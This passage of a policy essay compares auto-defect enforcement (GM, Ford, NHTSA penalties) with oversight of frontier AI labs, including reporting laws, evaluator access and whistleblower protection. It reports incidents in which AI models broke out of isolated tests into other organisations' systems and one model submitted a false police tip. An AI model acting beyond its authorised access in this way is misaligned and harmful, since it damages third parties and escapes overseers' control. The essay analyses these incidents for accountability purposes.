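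The FAST Act of December 2015 tripled the limit to $105 million, but only once NHTSA had issued a rule on how it sets penalties. The higher limit took effect on March 17, 2016, when the Secretary of Transportation certified to Congress that NHTSA had issued the rule, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Increase in Civil Penalty* (2016). Adjusted for inflation, the limit is now $139,356,994, according to eCFR's *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49*.

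Each vehicle counts as a separate violation, with a maximum fine of $27,874, so a company reaches the overall limit at about 5,000 vehicles. For a recall of two million cars, the present limit works out to about $70 a car, compared with $17.50 in GM's case.

### Would delay have paid at GM?

Bromiley and Marcus set out the choice facing a company that thinks only about money:

G = I − P × C

A carmaker can expect to gain from selling a defective product if the chance of having to recall it is less than the extra income from not fixing it divided by the cost of the recall. The estimated break-even chance for the Pinto was between 14 and 16 percent.

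That range is narrower than their evidence justifies. They paired their low estimate of income ($5.3 million) with their low estimate of costs ($33.8 million), and their high estimate of income ($21 million) with their high estimate of costs ($150.8 million). Pairing low income with high costs gives less than 4 percent, and pairing high income with low costs gives 62 percent.

The same method gives a rough answer for GM. In cars not yet built, replacing the slot in the key with a hole would have cost less than a dollar a car, or less than $2 million for two million cars. GM expected its first recall, of 778,563 cars, to cost $41.3 million. At the same cost per car, recalling two million would have cost about $106 million. If GM avoided either expense and was then caught, it would have to pay for both the recall and the penalties.

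The table gives the chance of being caught below which doing nothing would have been cheaper.

| Expense avoided | With the $35 million civil penalty | With today's maximum penalty | With the $35 million penalty and the $900 million forfeiture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the key before sale ($2 million) | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Recalling cars already sold ($106 million) | 75% | 43% | 10% |

Changing the key early was clearly worth the cost. Even if GM faced only the civil penalty, skipping the change made financial sense only if the company had at least a 98.6 percent chance of never being caught. Once the cars were on the road, the civil penalty was a weak deterrent, because a company with even a one-in-three chance of not being caught would have saved money by keeping quiet. The criminal forfeiture was a much stronger deterrent.

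The compensation fund lowers the figures in the last column further, because GM set no limit on its payouts and a longer delay would normally mean more victims. Lost sales and other lawsuits would lower all the figures. But nobody at GM in 2005 could have predicted a $900 million forfeiture. The maximum civil penalty then was around $15 million, which puts the break-even chance for a recall at about 88 percent.

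The chance that a company is caught is the hardest number to estimate. Bromiley and Marcus cite a Center for Auto Safety count of 29 recall requests by NHTSA between 1981 and 1987. Only seven of the requests led to any recall, and only one of those recalls covered all the vehicles the agency had named. NHTSA already suspected a defect in these cases, so the chance was presumably lower for defects it had not noticed. Early warning reports and data from cars have probably raised the chance of being caught since then, but nobody can measure that chance without knowing how many defects stay hidden.

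GM's managers may not have made any such calculation. The engineers who rejected the change to the key in 2005 thought the problem was an annoyance, so they had no reason to weigh a penalty for hiding a safety defect. Ford's Grush–Saunby paper, which people most often cite as a calculation of this kind, was about a proposed federal rule. The cost of a fix and the fine for hiding a defect also fall on different people at different times. An engineer who adds a dollar to the price of a car has to defend it at the next budget meeting, while shareholders may pay the fine ten years later, when someone else is in charge.

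A larger fine can still help if it persuades senior executives to hire more investigators and listen to them. It has less direct effect on an engineer who doesn't see the danger. Toyota is a better example of a company that penalties might have deterred, because someone there estimated the cost of the pedal recall it had avoided.

### Ford after its 2024 consent order

In November 2024 Ford agreed to a $165 million penalty over its late recall of faulty rearview cameras, the second largest in NHTSA's history after Takata's. In July 2020, two months before the recall, NHTSA had asked Ford about complaints. In August Ford showed the agency data on several models with high failure rates. NHTSA also found that Ford had given it inaccurate or incomplete information and failed to file required quarterly reports. Ratchet+Wrench reported that Ford disagreed.

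Ford's penalty totaled $165 million, almost five times what GM had paid NHTSA, although Ford's delay lasted months and GM's lasted years. But NHTSA announced that Ford had to pay only $65 million up front. Another $55 million was deferred, and Ford was to spend the remaining $45 million on meeting the order's requirements, including a laboratory for examining electronic parts and a system for tracing components to individual cars. An independent third party oversees the work for at least three years.

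NHTSA also required Ford to review every recall from the previous three years and file new ones if it had left out affected vehicles. This is one of the few checks that doesn't depend on an outsider noticing a problem. But it covers only defects that had already led to a recall, so it would not necessarily reveal one that Ford had never reported.

Ford then issued 152 recalls in 2025, breaking an industry record about a decade old, according to Wehner and Genovese's *Ford shatters decade-old recall record with 152 safety alerts issued this year* (2025). Its 2026 total had reached 13.5 million vehicles by July, Carscoops reported in *Ford Hit 13.5 Million Recalls This Year* (2026). Such totals can count a car twice if it has two faults.

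These figures could mean that Ford builds worse cars, that it now reports faults it would once have missed or ignored, or both. The order was likely to produce more recalls. Repeat recalls are harder to present as progress. In June 2026 Ford recalled more than 387,000 vehicles for a second time because earlier repairs had failed (Hughes, 2026, *Ford Can't Even Get Recalls Right, Has To Re-Recall Over 387,000 Vehicles*). To judge whether the order has made Ford recall vehicles sooner, NHTSA would need to compare the time from first warning to recall before and after the order.

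That August Ford hired David Hines, a longtime NHTSA official, as its chief auto safety officer. He leads a team drawn from engineering, software, purchasing and other departments, and reports to Ford's general counsel, according to AutoSpies' *Ford Hires Former NHTSA Official To Stop Steady Flow Of Recalls* (2026). This arrangement could get a warning quickly to someone with influence. It also places safety under the executive responsible for defending the company in court, and GM's lawyers had struggled to combine safety with legal defense.

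### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

NHTSA has fewer people to do this work than when it penalized Ford. Its staff fell 30 percent, from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). The administration asked for a 6.8 percent cut in the agency's funding for 2026, and Congress gave the agency $23 million less than the administration requested.

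The agency has kept opening cases. Besides its inquiry into Tesla's late crash reports, it warned in August 2026 that some older Fords posed "unreasonable" safety risks (Mion, 2026, *Some older Ford vehicles pose 'unreasonable' safety risks, regulators warn*). In November it began investigating more than a million Honda and Acura vehicles after complaints that their engines would not restart (Vimal, 2026, *US regulator probes one million Honda vehicles over restart failures*).

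NHTSA still investigates large carmakers, but a few prominent cases don't show whether overall enforcement has risen or fallen. Ford's penalty came four years after the late recall, so if the staff cuts weaken enforcement, the effect may not appear in fines until near the end of the decade.

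## What the car cases imply for safety teams in AI companies

NHTSA has lost staff, but it can still demand a carmaker's records and order a recall. No federal agency has comparable power over Anthropic, OpenAI and the other American companies that build the most capable, or "frontier", AI models. In September 2026 senators were negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). For now, these companies mostly decide for themselves whether to hold back a dangerous model.

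Safety teams in AI companies do work that resembles that of a carmaker's test engineers and defect investigators. In the car cases, what happened to a warning often depended on who could order a recall, whom the safety staff reported to, what the company had to disclose and how soon, and whether an outsider could examine the evidence. The same questions apply to AI companies, but the parallels are inferences from the car cases, not established findings about AI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues for stronger legal protection for whistleblowers and takes its precedents from finance, where Congress acted after the collapse of Enron and the 2008 crisis.

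### Who can stop a release

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's risks and recommends what to do. The company's leaders then decide, and the board can reverse their decision. Under Anthropic's 2025 safety policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" made the decision. Before going ahead, they had to send the decision and the evidence for it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company.

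In both arrangements the safety staff advise and executives decide, as at GM, where three vice presidents made the final decision on recalls. Hyundai and Kia had to give their American safety officers the power to order a recall without the parent company's approval. Neither arrangement gives a safety chief comparable power.

That power would have helped in only some of the car cases. At Takata, Bob Schubert took examples of falsified reports to a vice president, but the falsification continued. A safety officer able to stop shipments might have ended it. At GM, the safety director was among those who knew about the ignition switch defect in 2012 and kept it out of the recall process, so giving that person a veto would probably have changed little.

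Controlling releases is also not enough, because AI models can do harm before release. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A carmaker's prototype can hurt people on a test track, but it is unlikely to breach another company's computer systems. An AI company therefore needs someone with the authority to stop tests and internal use as well as launches.

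Axios reported on November 24, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

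An account of employees' fears can't establish how dangerous the models are. But both replies address the worry directly, which suggests that the companies' leaders knew about it. GM's vice presidents, by contrast, weren't asked to decide on the switch problem until late 2013. If Axios is right, the AI companies' executives have heard the warning and now have to decide what to do about it.

### Whom the safety staff answer to

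Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, is one of its founders. Somebody that senior can presumably get the chief executive's attention, which GM's investigators struggled to do, but a founder also has an interest in the company's success. Ford's new safety chief has a different conflict of interest, because he reports to the executive responsible for defending Ford in court.

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, lets companies set these reporting lines themselves, but it requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally. The company must send the person who made a report monthly updates, and must normally share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. A rule like this might have brought the Takata engineers' complaints to the board's attention, though it couldn't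 have made the directors act on them.

One departure from OpenAI shows how little an outsider can tell about whether such channels work. David Robinson, who led the writing of the company's safety reports, had quit by early October 2026 and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Robinson's criticism deserves attention because he was well placed to know how the reports were written, but it is a judgment about a workplace and isn't evidence that anyone altered a report, as Takata's staff did.

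In the other departure, Sayidali and colleagues write, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Whoever is right, her colleagues may become more cautious, as the GM employee Oakley was.

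### What must leave the company, and how soon

Three laws now set deadlines for reporting AI incidents, although New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027.

| Law | What the company must report | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle safety law | A safety defect | Five working days | About $139 million for a related series of violations |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
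| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident involving a model with "systemic risk" | Without undue delay | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's voluntary code of practice adds specific deadlines for companies that sign it, from two days when a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

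How strict the deadlines are depends on what counts as an incident. In SB 53 the term covers deaths or injuries from a loss of control or from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. A catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. NHTSA can demand a recall over a far smaller danger. GM has acknowledged 15 deaths from its ignition switch, in crashes spread over about a decade.

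SB 53's reporting deadline also runs from the discovery of an incident. Judge Jackson held in the X-car case that a carmaker's duties arise when it should have determined that a defect exists. Without a similar reading of SB 53, a company that searches its records less carefully would have fewer incidents to report.

SB 53 relies mainly on companies' own policies to address dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, and California can fine it for breaking its own rules. This makes the developer's voluntary promises enforceable, but the developer writes them and can revise them. The developer must also regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The law's strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for which a $1 million fine is less than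 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand documents and access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and require the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. That last power is the closest equivalent in these laws to NHTSA's power to order a recall.

Congress may override the American state laws. A bipartisan House draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate draft that Stan described would also override them but give AI companies a legal duty of care. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that a separate House bill would require audits and transparency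 reports from frontier developers. If Congress overrode the state laws without creating an equivalent federal duty to report, American regulators would learn less than they do now.

### The false police tip

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police page, the model filled in a form suggesting it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to Anderson (2026) in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*.

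Anthropic discovered the false tip more than two months after its AI sent it, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that the company told the police on October 7. That was 81 days after the tip and, if the reported timing is right, at most about 19 days after the discovery. The police had marked the tip as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that they still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

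Two days after telling the police, the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It described the impact of this and similar cases as minimal and said it had notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. The company did not name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The company also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

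Most of the delay therefore came before anyone at Anthropic is known to have noticed the tip, which makes it a failure to detect. There is no evidence of concealment. SB 53 would probably not have required a report, because nobody died or was injured and the tip posed no catastrophic risk. The police still had a reasonable complaint, since a false lead can waste detectives' time and distress a victim's family.

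Anthropic had already found more serious incidents in much the same way. After OpenAI's July disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. OpenAI's disclosure seems to have prompted Anthropic's search, much as one carmaker's recall can prompt competitors to check their own cars.

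That search missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. They included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other case as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). All four break-ins happened because a setup error connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet; Claude had been told it was in a simulation.

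Anthropic learned of the January break-in about seven months late, and only because an outsider needed the files. GM also depended on an outsider, the expert in the Melton lawsuit, to explain its switches. But GM's investigators had spent nearly two years investigating the problem, while Anthropic apparently didn't know there was a problem.

Keeping more logs does not solve this alone. Anthropic published the results of its huge scan on September 9, yet the false tip seems to have surfaced later. The scan may not have included that transcript, or it may have flagged nothing because the staff were looking for break-ins. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's safety assessment, also describes a gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous uses. The company took eleven months to notice the gap and later had to reassess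 the risk that someone would use its models to make known chemical or biological weapons.

### METR and the August risk report

The dispute over Anthropic's August report is a closer parallel to the car cases because people inside the company already had the relevant estimate, which was of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Brinsa (2026) argues in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that if models help to build their successors, whether oversight happens depends on what is done in the time between an internal advance and its disclosure.

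Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold for AI speeding up AI research. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI was contributing much, and AI could plausibly be the reason (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In its public report in August, Anthropic described a considerable speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa). In a private version that METR had access to, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

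METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a Korean summary of METR's work, says METR found that the public report had understated the evidence of acceleration.

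The public sentence accurately stated Anthropic's best estimate but left out the company's doubt about it. That doubt mattered because the estimate was so close to the threshold. Readers of the public version could reasonably have concluded that the threshold was further away than Anthropic's staff believed.

This doesn't prove concealment. Anthropic gave METR the private version and let it publish the difference, which a company trying to hide its doubts would be very unlikely to do. The same argument only partly helped Cruise, and Anthropic's public wording was likewise less informative than what it gave the evaluators. But Cruise left a known event, the dragging, out of a legally required report, while Anthropic simplified an uncertain estimate.

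Anthropic said on November 10, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows either basis, so the announcement doesn't show whether the July models had already met the threshold.

Carmakers also had to judge when growing evidence had to be reported, but courts and NHTSA could overrule them. Anthropic was applying a threshold it had written itself to a quantity that nobody can measure precisely. METR estimated that in October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

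### Who can check the evidence

METR's staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR controlled its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could refuse individual requests and redact anything not already public.

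Anthropic used that right heavily. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish acknowledged this made METR's work harder to check, and said the details were also commercially sensitive. METR said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

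The reason for withholding the evidence is plausible. If the evidence describes how Anthropic speeds up its research, publishing it could help rivals do the same, which could harm both safety and Anthropic's business. But because this reason also serves the company's commercial interests, outsiders can't take it on trust. Carmakers have trade secrets too, and NHTSA can read them and keep them from the public. The weakness in Anthropic's arrangement is that no public authority has a clear right to see what METR saw.

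The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena the full evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) supports the idea in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, while praising Anthropic for allowing the investigation. SB 53 offers a more modest safeguard. Companies that redact the documents it requires them to publish must describe what they removed and why, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the originals for five years.

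The terms of outside reviews also vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked publication but redacted nothing. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the evaluators said they would note any redaction that mattered to their conclusions.

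An evaluator invited by a company can influence it. METR found that an earlier Anthropic report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to change the public version. GM's and Toyota's monitors could also get changes made, but their reports went to the company and prosecutors, so METR has given the public more information than they did. Prosecutors had required those monitors, however. Partway through METR's assessment, according to the Korean summary, Anthropic dropped a check of how it divided its computing power, although the contract had included it. A company under a court-backed agreement could not have done that so easily.

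As a further check, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review of the August report. Mowshowitz noted in an earlier article, *Anthropic Risk Report*, that the trust had this authority but had not used it.

### Protection for whistleblowers

SB 53 bars companies from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but it protects only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. A similar rule in the car industry would probably have covered Kim Gwang-ho, whose team at Hyundai handled recall decisions. It might not have covered the GM electrical engineer who worked out why the airbags were failing, because he had been brought in to help with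 someone else's investigation.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The protections were still a proposal when Sayidali and colleagues wrote on August 20.

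The wording matters because many of the risks that worry AI safety staff are not illegal. An OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned the government might have had no clear federal protection, and most state laws protect only people who report lawbreaking. Grassley's bill would not give whistleblowers a share of penalties, which is how NHTSA paid Kim, but in AI there may be no large penalty to share.

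Confidentiality agreements can also keep people quiet. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The federal proposals would also stop companies from forcing retaliation disputes into private arbitration, where the public might never hear of them. In the Firestone case, confidential settlements similarly helped keep claims out of public view.

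### Where the comparison breaks down

AI has no equivalent of car law's workable definition of a defect, which took years of lawsuits to develop. Car law's test is whether there are more than a trivial number of failures, and language models make mistakes so often that it could make every one of them defective. A test based on mass casualties would miss almost every warning. The acceleration threshold doesn't describe a failure, because a model that speeds up research is doing what its developer wanted.

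Engineers can usually find the physical cause of a defect in a car, and the fix is often cheap. Ford had a one-dollar baffle for the Pinto, and GM had a longer plunger for its ignition switch. An AI developer that discovers a dangerous tendency in a model may not know its cause or have a reliable way to remove it. That makes some delay more understandable, but it also makes an early warning more valuable, because holding the model back may be the only remedy.

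Car crashes leave wreckage, police reports and often data from a recorder. A state trooper used public complaints and one crashed car to connect the Cobalt's ignition key to its airbag failures. An AI model that misleads someone or enters a computer system may leave no evidence that the victim recognizes. The developer may have a complete log of what the model did, which is more than GM had for most of its cars, but nobody outside the company can buy an unreleased model and take it apart. Even METR worked from records and interviews and did not try Anthropic's unreleased models.

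AI safety staff have also voiced their worries far more publicly than the engineers at Ford, GM or Takata did. The Takata engineers' memos came out about a decade after they were written. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter about the risks of AI. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning. According to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, people close to the talks said his resignation was the main reason for a bipartisan Senate safety bill.

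This openness makes it less likely that a whole industry could keep a known hazard secret for ten years. It does less to stop one company from keeping a particular test result to itself. Coxon and Robinson could describe in general terms the dangers they saw, but people who resign lose access to the company's records, and outsiders still need the company's permission to check their warnings.
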